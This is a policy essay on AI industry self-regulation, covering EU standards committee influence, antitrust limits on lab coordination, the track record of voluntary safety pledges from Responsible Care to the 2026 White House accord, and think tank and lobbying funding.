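The European Union's AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk systems, such as managing risk and keeping records. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, turns these duties into technical standards. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching duty. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but following the standard will usually be the safest option.

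Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025. It classed 55 percent as representatives of companies or consultancies and 9 percent as civil society. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google each had more than one representative. Critics also object that the work involves political choices, such as deciding how much bias is acceptable. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that standards bodies would make such choices under the Act with little democratic control.

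The count of members shows that access is unequal, but not that companies control the committee. Experts draft the text, while national standards bodies cast the formal votes. Company representatives don't form a bloc, since a German machine maker that buys AI may want strict duties on the American firm that sells it. Consultants are hard to classify because some advise public bodies. But a count can also understate company influence if employers pay engineers to attend every drafting session while a union's only delegate covers several committees. European trade union and consumer organisations have a recognised right to take part, but they cannot vote.

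A standards committee needs the knowledge of company engineers, and defenders of the system warn that a standard written without them might require tests that nobody can run. But company employees need not lead the drafting or outnumber everyone else, because a committee can question engineers as witnesses and pay independent specialists to write the text. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law, though the value of this safeguard depends on whether its reviewers have the expertise to notice the shortfall.

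### Finding out whose wording survived

A membership count shows who could have influenced a standard. To find out who did, an investigator can compare successive drafts with the changes that members requested:

1. Collect every dated draft and the comments on it. ISO and CEN committees use a form that records the clause, the proposed change and the committee's response. Committees usually keep these forms private, so the investigator may need help from a participant. Drafts open for public comment are easier to get, and JTC 21 released one on quality management in October 2025.
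2. Divide each submission into single changes. Coders who cannot see the proposer's name then mark whether each one strengthens a duty, weakens it or does neither.
3. Search the next draft for wording that was in the proposal but not in the previous draft. Software can find shared runs of six or more words, and a person should check for paraphrases.
4. Look for other origins. Two members may both have copied a phrase from the AI Act or an older ISO standard.

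Suppose a draft standard reads, "The provider shall test the system for bias," and a company proposes changing it to "The provider should, where feasible, test the system for bias." In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. If the next draft reads, "The provider shall, where feasible, test the system for bias," the company failed to make the test optional but gained an exception. A simple count of accepted comments might record the proposal as rejected.

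The totals need as much care as the wording. These figures are also invented:

| Proposed changes | Submitted | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, weakening a duty | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Companies, strengthening a duty | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Civil society, strengthening a duty | 25 | 10 | 40% |

The committee accepted everyone's proposals at the same rate, yet it weakened duties 40 times and strengthened them 18 times. Companies had the most effect because they submitted the most proposals. Paying for more outside experts would address that problem. If the committee had instead accepted 40 percent of company proposals and 10 percent of civil society's, more experts would help much less. In that case, the investigator should look at who chairs the meetings and how they decide.

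This method cannot detect influence on the first draft, because there is no earlier text to compare it with. The investigator should record who wrote that draft and who employed them. Matching wording is also weak evidence of influence if most of the committee already wanted the change.

### What antitrust law lets rivals enforce

Companies can use a standard to shut out a competitor. In 1980 American steel producers wanted to keep plastic electrical conduit out of a widely used safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its meeting, where a proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the producers could not claim immunity from antitrust law just because governments routinely adopted the code.

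American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal almost automatically. They usually judge joint standards by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A good motive does not by itself make an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, because the law does not let rivals defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

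The subscribers suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google make a similar point. They sued in federal court in California on September 18, 2026. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the four named plaintiffs seek to represent paying users across the country. They allege that the agreement largely took shape on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three companies expressed support the same day. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

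The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask the government for rules or an exemption. AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes their objection to a "shortcut" that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". That statement can support the plaintiffs, because it suggests a motive for a joint deal, or the companies, because the staff were asking governments to act.

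The case is weakest on the alleged agreement. Executives can say publicly that a slowdown would be good without promising each other anything, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, and OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the company need not wait for an exemption "to begin the work". The plaintiffs can read Altman's reply as an offer to coordinate, but it is equally consistent with a company acting alone. Private messages or matching changes to release schedules would be much better evidence.

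Fear of such cases already discourages cooperation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say privately that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason for not collaborating more on security. The CEI, a free-market advocacy group, notes that the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The antitrust agencies are now consulting on new guidance, and the CEI wants it to cover AI safety. Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect safety work by law, as it already protects the sharing of cybersecurity information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also looks for ways to permit joint testing and information-sharing while keeping the core principles of competition law.

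A broad exemption calls for caution. The American Action Forum points to Agri Stats, an information exchange for meat producers that recently settled a government case alleging it had circulated sensitive data that helped its users raise prices and cut output. Sharing details of a security flaw through an AI forum is quite different, but sharing release dates may be similar.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body for frontier AI, but its enforcement powers remain undecided (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. A government agency approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Without a public supervisor, the AI body would lack both that check and the legal protection that supervision can give to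 rivals who discipline each other. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but the White House plan stalled.

The body's scope could also cause problems. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the plan by 李, reports that the body may certify auditors and set the thresholds that decide which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of openly available models are not expected to be in the first evaluations, but they could later be subject to standards written by their competitors. Some people in the industry fear that this would create a barrier to entry.

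A forum can fairly cite antitrust law as a reason not to order a member to delay a model, and to be careful about expelling members. Expelling a company under published criteria, after a hearing, carries less legal risk if the company only loses its place at workshops than if customers will stop buying its models. The forum cannot fairly cite antitrust law to excuse a board without outsiders, secret minutes or a donor's veto over a grantee's paper.

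## Judging voluntary safety commitments

Between 1987 and 1996 the American chemical industry cut its toxic emissions, weighted by toxicity, by nearly half. Partway through, its main trade association launched Responsible Care, a pledge that committed members to reduce pollution. Companies that never joined improved at least as fast as those that did, so anyone who looked only at the members' falling emissions might have given the pledge too much credit.

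To judge a pledge, an investigator has to estimate what companies would have done without it. Researchers could do this for the chemical industry because American law required thousands of plants to report their emissions every year. AI companies have made several rounds of safety pledges since 2023, but nobody has comparable data on their conduct.

### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association created the programme in October 1989. Five years earlier a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the American public blamed the whole industry. Favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

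The codes covered effort but not results. Members had to reduce waste continually, but each set its own target. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* points out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members graded themselves once a year, and no outside check was required. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when the study was published in 2000, the association had never expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes.

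King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size, separately for each line of business and year, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction. Companies with worse scores were more likely to belong to the association, perhaps because they had the most to gain from its good name.

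In a model that compared members with non-members, members improved more slowly. A second model used fixed effects, which compare each company with itself over time, and showed no significant effect. That is a weak test, because only companies that joined or left during the period provide any information about the programme, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that membership did harm, and more confident that it did not help.

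They also found that non-members sped up after 1990, while members kept to about their earlier pace. One possible reason is that the programme drew campaigners' and regulators' attention to the companies outside it. If so, a comparison with non-members would understate the programme's benefit to the public.

Self-selection could distort the comparison in either direction. Companies that struggled to cut pollution may have joined to learn from others, which would make members look bad even if the programme helped them. Others may have joined to get credit for cuts they already planned, so members could look good without the programme having any effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being measured.

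Their example is Dow Chemical. Suppose regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there. Joining the programme then takes Dow less work, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The Louisiana plant's own pollution played no part in that decision, so a later change there is better evidence of what membership does. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, since that plant would improve with or without the programme.

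| Estimate | Comparison | Result for members |
|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox, first model | Members against non-members, 1990–1996 | Slower improvement |
| King and Lenox, fixed effects | Each company against itself | No significant effect |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, working paper | 2,735 plants of 1,523 firms, 1988–2001, corrected for self-selection | No reduction; in several versions, 7–9% more toxic air pollution for a plant's size |
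| The same economists' journal article of 2013 | 3,278 plants of 1,759 firms, 1988–2001, corrected for self-selection | 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution |

People still quote the working paper's estimate of a 7 to 9 percent increase in pollution, but the published estimate is 15.9 percent. The two are not strictly comparable, because the lower one covers only air pollution and adjusts for the number of employees. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 percent a year, so a 15.9 percent increase would cancel nearly four years of progress. The size of the estimate depends on the sample and the measure, so I would put more weight on the absence of any reduction than on the exact increase.

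The programme did better on accidents. In another paper on the same years, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by roughly two-thirds. A company has its own reasons to avoid an explosion, which can destroy its plant and kill its staff, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. An investigator should therefore judge each promise in a pledge separately, because the pledge may work only where the company's interests already align with the public's.

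The industry also gained from the programme. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to others in the industry after Bhopal, and less after Responsible Care began. Members may have earned some of that protection by having fewer accidents. But the programme also made it harder for outsiders to tell companies apart, which helped the worst polluters most.

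The association began to require outside certification in the 2000s. These studies use data from 2001 or earlier, so they cannot show whether certification fixed the programme. Certifiers examine a company's management system, and a company with excellent procedures can still set a modest emissions target.

### Nuclear power's inspectors

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", because one more accident could close everyone's reactors. INPO sends teams of specialists to inspect its members' plants. It shares the grades among chief executives, who want to avoid ranking last.

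The political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox note that INPO had advantages the chemical association lacked. It had far fewer members, and regulation limited competition between them. It also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

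However, the evidence for INPO's effect is weaker in one respect than the evidence against Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that when almost every company in an industry joins a programme at once, researchers have no outsiders to compare with the members. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Plants became safer, but nobody can say very precisely how much of the improvement came from INPO.

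Like nuclear reactor operators, frontier AI developers are few, and an accident at one hurts the others. But unlike the operators, they compete fiercely, and no federal agency licenses their models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. An AI body that copied INPO's inspections would lack the backing of a regulator, which made a bad grade dangerous for reactor operators.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

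In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

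| Commitment | Examples of what earned a point | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | Marking AI-made images and audio | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publishing a model's capabilities and limits | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | Advancing safety research, protecting children | 55% |
| Information sharing | Telling governments or other companies about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find faults) | Tests by staff and by outsiders | 35% |
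| Society's greatest challenges | Supporting work on climate or disease | 35% |
| Reports from third parties | Paying outsiders who find faults | 34% |
| Security of model weights (the files that make up a model) | Limiting which staff have access | 17% |

The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The figure for model weights is 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 23 percent in its detailed results. The two figures differ because the detailed scores give Palantir full marks, while the text lists it among the eleven companies that scored zero.

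The watermarking score is inflated because companies that make no images or audio passed automatically. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average drops to about 47 percent. The scoring also involved a good deal of judgement. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent. If they would have agreed on about half by chance, that is a kappa of roughly 0.5. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

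The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent, while the other companies averaged 41 percent. These scores don't show that membership made companies keep their promises. They come from a single date, so they don't show whether any company improved after it signed the commitments or joined the Forum. Every company in the sample had signed, so the signatories can't be compared with companies that hadn't.

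The Forum's members also differed from other companies before it was founded. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the administration called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023 because their companies were at the forefront of the technology. These four companies signed the commitments in July and founded the Forum that month. They had large safety teams and lawyers used to dealing with governments, and would probably have published more than Adobe or Salesforce even without a pledge.

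Part of the result is also circular, because one indicator measures whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information on risks, and companies usually met it through membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Dropping that indicator, however, would narrow the gap only from about 34 points to 32.

Inflection, the only early signatory that stayed outside the Forum, scored 37 percent. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, which left few people to keep the company's promises, so the score is only weak evidence that signing early did little by itself.

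A company can also score low because it keeps its safety practices secret, even if it follows them. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that some companies met each security indicator in public, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. The scores are useful as a record of what outsiders could verify at the end of 2024, but a regulator should not treat them as grades for conduct.

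### Seoul and the rewriting of safety frameworks

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

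This pledge probably caused or hastened the frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. All four companies released them within about a week of the Paris summit, which was the deadline, although xAI's was only a draft. They would be unlikely to finish such documents in the same fortnight by chance. The pledge can't have caused the first frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which came out before those companies signed. Several signatories missed the deadline.

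It is easier for a company to publish a safety framework than to follow it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul, which Google denied. Those commitments set no deadline for publishing a safety report, so both sides could defend their reading.

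Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready, arguing that if it stopped while others continued, it would leave the field to less careful developers. Google DeepMind instead broadened its framework in September 2025 by adding harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks.

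The most informative revisions to a safety commitment are those made just before it would become burdensome to keep. Anthropic's framework required stronger protection for models that might help people make biological weapons. In May 2025 the company applied that protection to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model was dangerous enough to need it. This is good evidence that the framework affected the company's conduct. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard to exclude some threats from its own employees, so an investigator who checked the new model only against the revised text would have found full compliance.

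To catch changes that weaken a company's safety framework, investigators should save a dated copy of each version and compare it with the previous one. They should also record how many days passed between each change and the company's next major release. One weakening change in the weeks before a launch may be a coincidence, but if this happens repeatedly, the company is adjusting the framework to suit its plans.

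### The promises that became law, and the 2026 accord

Some of these promises are now legal requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

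California's law mostly requires a company to do what it has said it will do. The company still writes the framework and may amend it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. This gives developers a new reason to promise less, because a bold promise now carries a legal risk that a vague one doesn't. It is unclear whether companies have responded this way. Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 came a month after the law took effect, but the company gave other reasons, and it did have several.

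The White House accord of September 2026 added promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The accord also had no dates until December 3, when the six signatories agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments, which appear here with the evidence that an outsider should ask for:

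| Deadline | Commitment | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team already existed; whether it can stop a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, the scope of the contract and who receives the report |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Measurable targets with dates |
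| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The text, compared with the company's earlier framework |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | What the committee decided and who sits on it |

These commitments, like those in Responsible Care, are about effort. A company can meet all five without making any model safer, and the wording "aim to" means it could even miss the board meeting without breaking its word. Stan also reports that the companies set no deadline for the auditors. Auditors paid by the company may not be independent, but even a fully independent auditor can't change much before delivering a report.

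Several signatories had safety teams long before September 2026, so they may be able to keep the first commitment without changing anything. The audits are more likely to change something, since few developers have let an outsider check all their controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which an auditor could test directly.

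The government has also applied some informal pressure. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told AI companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The administration had already shown in July that it could decide who used new models. A company might therefore keep its word because it fears the government. That would make the accord closer to INPO than its text suggests, and it would make it hard to know what the promise itself contributed.

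### Do pledges replace laws or prepare them?

Critics often say that companies make pledges to avoid regulation. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in 2000. Suppose a law would be worth 30 to the public, and campaigners would have to spend 10 to get it passed. If companies voluntarily deliver benefits worth 21, the law would add only 9, which is less than the campaign would cost. The companies have avoided the law, but the public has 21 instead of the 20 it would have had after paying for a campaign.

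That result depends on people being able to see what the companies deliver. If companies deliver 5 and make it look like 21, the campaigners still give up, and the public ends up 15 worse off than with the law. Pre-emption is therefore most harmful where outsiders cannot check what companies do, which is the usual situation with AI.

The best evidence that companies use voluntary commitments to pre-empt regulation comes from other industries. The 1989 tobacco planning document described agreements that the companies promoted partly to prevent binding rules. Michael Givel, cited by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used once-confidential papers from the chemical industry's association to argue that its Responsible Care program was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. In the clearest AI example, OpenAI wrote to California's governor in August 2025 asking the state to treat developers as complying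 with state rules if they had signed certain federal or European agreements.

The accord fits the theory less well. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump opposes. Trump's opposition and the impasse in Congress both predate the accord, so it can't have caused the deadlock, though it may give opponents of a law a new argument.

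Pledges have also led to rules. In the 2023 commitments, companies said they would keep their promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Three months later, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) states that the order "built on" the commitments. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about fifteen months after Biden issued it. California's requirement, which covers a kind of document that companies first wrote voluntarily, has lasted longer.

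The accord could speed up the first outside audits, but it did not introduce the idea. Illinois had passed an audit requirement two months earlier, which takes effect in 2028. The News International points out that the accord's internal controls and outside audits also appear in state and federal draft rules. The accord might still lead to a federal requirement, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

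The same pledge can prepare the way for a weak law and pre-empt a strong one. To find out which effects a pledge had, an investigator should list the bills that were under consideration when companies signed it, then follow the amendments to each bill and the companies' letters about it. If sponsors dropped a duty and gave the pledge as their reason, or signatories cited the pledge when they asked for the duty to be removed, that would be evidence of pre-emption. A bill that copied the pledge's wording, added a penalty and won the signatories' support would be evidence of preparation.

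### Isolating a pledge's effect

A study of the accord should start by choosing outcomes that outsiders can measure. Three suitable ones are the number of days between a model's release and its safety report, the share of a fixed set of attacks that get past its safeguards, and the time a company takes to fix a fault after someone reports it. The number of incidents companies report would be a poor choice, because a company that keeps a promise to be open will report more of them and look worse. King and Lenox worried that honest reporting had made Responsible Care's members look dirtier in the same way.

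The investigators also need measurements from before September 29, 2026, when the companies signed. They can recover some of these from archived web pages, dated safety reports and older models that remain available. The same approach would improve the study of the 2023 commitments. Two coders could use archived pages to score 20 companies, including some that never signed, on the 30 indicators as of June 2023 and the end of 2024. At ten minutes per score, that would take 400 hours in total.

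Comparing signatories with other companies is not enough, because signatories may have been getting more careful anyway. A stronger design also compares the practices that the pledge covers with safety practices that it leaves out. These figures are invented:

| Share of practices in place | Before the pledge | After the pledge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories, practices in the pledge | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
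| Signatories, other safety practices | 35% | 50% | +15 points |
| Other companies, practices in the pledge | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Other companies, other safety practices | 25% | 40% | +15 points |

Signatories improved the pledged practices by 15 points more than their other practices. Companies that didn't sign also improved the pledged practices more than their others, by 5 points, perhaps because of a new law or a frightening incident. The 10-point difference is the estimated effect of the pledge. This estimate would be too high if signatories had moved staff away from their other safety work to keep the promise, and too low if the other companies had copied the signatories.

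There are few companies to compare under the accord. Microsoft and Amazon are the obvious comparison group because they build frontier models and did not sign, although Microsoft is closely tied to OpenAI and Amazon to Anthropic. There are 28 ways to pick two companies from these eight, so the probability that Microsoft and Amazon would be the two that improved least by chance is 1 in 28, or 3.6 percent. The study could detect only a very consistent effect, because any less clear-cut result would miss the usual 5 percent threshold.

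The task force could get better evidence by randomizing the order of audits. It could ask three of the six signatories, chosen at random, to complete a full audit in the first half of 2027 and the other three in the second half. Investigators would compare the two groups at midyear. There are 20 ways to choose which three companies go first, so even a perfect result would have a 5 percent probability of arising by luck. Repeating the lottery the following year would make the test much more convincing, because there would be 400 possible combinations.

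## Judging think tanks and policy campaigns

A company that wants to shape a law can lobby the people writing it, help to elect them, or pay for the research they read. American law requires public reports on most lobbying and election spending, but it does not require think tanks to name their donors. Researchers have mapped think tank funding most thoroughly in defence, so that field is the best place to learn what such a map can prove.

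### Money from the military and its suppliers

The American military helped to invent the modern think tank. According to RAND's *Our History*, the Army Air Forces created Project RAND in 1946, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to keep the scientists who had helped win the war working on military problems. RAND became an independent non-profit in 1948, but the government is still its main customer. Federal agencies, some of them civilian, supplied 92 percent of its American contract and grant revenue in the 2025 financial year, according to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Their share of its total income was lower, because RAND also received $97 million in gifts.

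RAND acknowledges that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its research topics and questions. That doesn't show whether clients also influence its findings. RAND refuses money from firms whose main business is supplying the Pentagon, which removes one conflict of interest, but the Pentagon is itself a client and has its own preferences about weapons and budgets.

The Quincy Institute, a think tank that opposes what it considers an overly militarised foreign policy, runs a public tracker of think tank funding. Its report *Big Ideas and Big Money* covers 50 think tanks, which received at least $34.7 million from large defence companies from 2019 to 2023. The Atlantic Council, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) received 60 percent of that. The true total is probably higher, because many think tanks publish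 only ranges, which the tracker counts at their lowest value, and 18 of the 50 disclose almost nothing.

The brief also reports that 79 percent of think tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee came from organisations with contractor money, and that 34 percent came from organisations that disclose no donors. These figures are very unlikely to both be shares of all the witnesses, because the tracker relies on what think tanks disclose. If the 79 percent covers only witnesses whose employers disclose donors, about 52 percent of all witnesses came from organisations with known contractor money.

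Such figures measure presence, meaning how often funded experts appear. The best-known example is the Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, which counted mentions of 33 think tanks in three American newspapers, in articles about military support for Ukraine. It found that the newspapers were more than seven times as likely to cite a think tank with defence money as one without. But there were 21 funded think tanks and only six unfunded ones:

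| Think tanks | Number | Mentions | Average each | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With defence money | 21 | 1,064 | 51 | 34 |
| Without defence money | 6 | 147 | 25 | 5 |
| Without defence money, leaving out Human Rights Watch | 5 | 29 | 6 | 5 |

The average funded think tank got about twice as many mentions as the average unfunded one. But Human Rights Watch accounts for most of the unfunded mentions, and without it the ratio is nearly nine to one. There are so few unfunded organisations that a single one can change the result this much. Fame is also a confounder, because the ten highest-ranked think tanks on the list all had defence money, and reporters tend to call people they have heard of.

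The category of "funded" think tanks is also broad. It includes RAND, because money from the Pentagon itself counts, and the Carnegie Endowment, which gets less than 1 percent of its income from defence contractors. None of the Carnegie press comments in the study supported more American military spending or arms sales for the war.

The study also examined what the experts wrote. Think tanks with a lot of contractor money often called for more weapons, while Human Rights Watch wrote about war crimes and Carnegie mostly about Russian politics. These organisations were answering different questions, so the contrast is weak evidence of what any of them would have written with other donors. The brief claims only a correlation.

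Evidence of influence comes mainly from insiders. The Quincy Institute describes interviews by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas with think tank staff and grant managers who worked on nuclear weapons policy. Outright censorship was relatively rare, but nearly all the analysts said they censored themselves to avoid alienating funders. Disgruntled analysts may have been more willing to talk, but this is less of a concern with the grant manager who said that a recipient knows it might lose its funding "if they're very disloyal".

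Leaked emails show what donors can, and sometimes can't, get for their money. When the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates commented on an Atlantic Council draft about Iran, the author accepted some small changes but kept her main argument. In 2016 CNAS received $250,000 to write a private report on whether the Emirates should join an agreement that restricts exports of missiles and drones. Its chief executive sent the ambassador the proposal and asked whether it was what he had in mind. The ambassador later wrote that the report would "help push the debate in the right direction".

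The CNAS emails establish a tie between the think tank and its client, and they are good evidence that the client shaped the project. They do not show that the client changed the conclusion, because CNAS had no earlier work on the same question to compare. The United States announced plans to sell the Emirates armed drones in 2020, but nothing in the emails shows that officials relied on a report from four years earlier.

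A 2026 update extended the tracker to 75 think tanks. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) suggests that money from contractors and foreign governments "might explain" why so many think tanks backed the American war on Iran, but it doesn't test the idea. It also names three think tanks that promoted the war but reveal nothing about their donors, so nobody can correlate their opinions with their funding.

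### What AI companies pay think tanks

The defence tracker includes AI money only incidentally. It covers IBM and Palantir because they have government contracts, but its published list of added companies doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. In the Ukraine study, Microsoft was the only "defence" donor to the Center for American Progress. Someone studying AI policy would classify that gift differently.

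Without a ready-made map, an investigator has to build one from think tanks' own disclosures, which differ in ways that matter:

- The Brookings Institution doesn't let companies give anonymously, but it sometimes lets individuals do so. A gift from OpenAI would appear on its donor list, while a gift from an OpenAI executive might not.
- The Council on Foreign Relations puts its largest corporate members in one band that starts at $100,000, so a reader can't tell $100,000 from $10 million.
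- CSIS lists its donors on its website, but a report names only donors who paid for that particular report. If general funds paid for it, a reader has to check the website to see whether companies with a stake in the subject support CSIS.
- The American Enterprise Institute publishes no donor list, but a moderator at one of its events thanked two weapons companies on the panel for their support. Recordings of AI events are worth checking for the same reason.

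Companies' websites provide a little information about which groups they fund. Google lists policy groups that its US government affairs team supports, but not the amounts. Witnesses before House committees must also file a form with questions about conflicts of interest, but many leave it incomplete, and the Senate has no equivalent.

These records are too sparse to support a total for 2025 and 2026. Anyone who quotes a total should be able to explain how it treats general support, gifts from executives and free access to models.

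The best-documented dispute about a frontier developer's money dates from 2017. That June, Barry Lynn, who ran a programme on monopolies at the think tank New America, praised the European Union for fining Google €2.4 billion. New America's president soon told him his team had to leave. The New York Times reported that Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999. New America denied that Google had anything to do with the decision and blamed Lynn's conduct towards colleagues.

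The timing is suspicious, and the think tank lost its most prominent critics of Google. But Lynn had criticised monopolies there for years while Google was a donor, so it is unlikely that Google controlled everything. Emails between Google and the think tank from that June would be much stronger evidence of influence than the size of the gifts.

### Lobbying and elections

OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an article by the watchdog group POGO. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

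These totals don't show what the companies wanted. Some companies favour more oversight, as POGO notes, and Nvidia has other interests in Washington, such as export rules. To find out what each company wanted, an investigator should match the bills named in its filings with its public letters about those bills.

Election spending has the same problem. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance law, found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated election groups. It describes this as an effort to drown out ordinary voters. But the donors it counts include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who funds a group opposed to most AI regulation, and Anthropic, which funds the pro-safeguards group Public First Action. The total shows how much the industry cares about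 the election, but not what the industry as a whole was asking for.

The main group on the deregulation side is Leading the Future, a super PAC that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the group was in trouble by October 2026. It had declared no new donations for the previous quarter. On October 14, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) described the money from safety groups as a sign of unusual power dynamics in the AI race.

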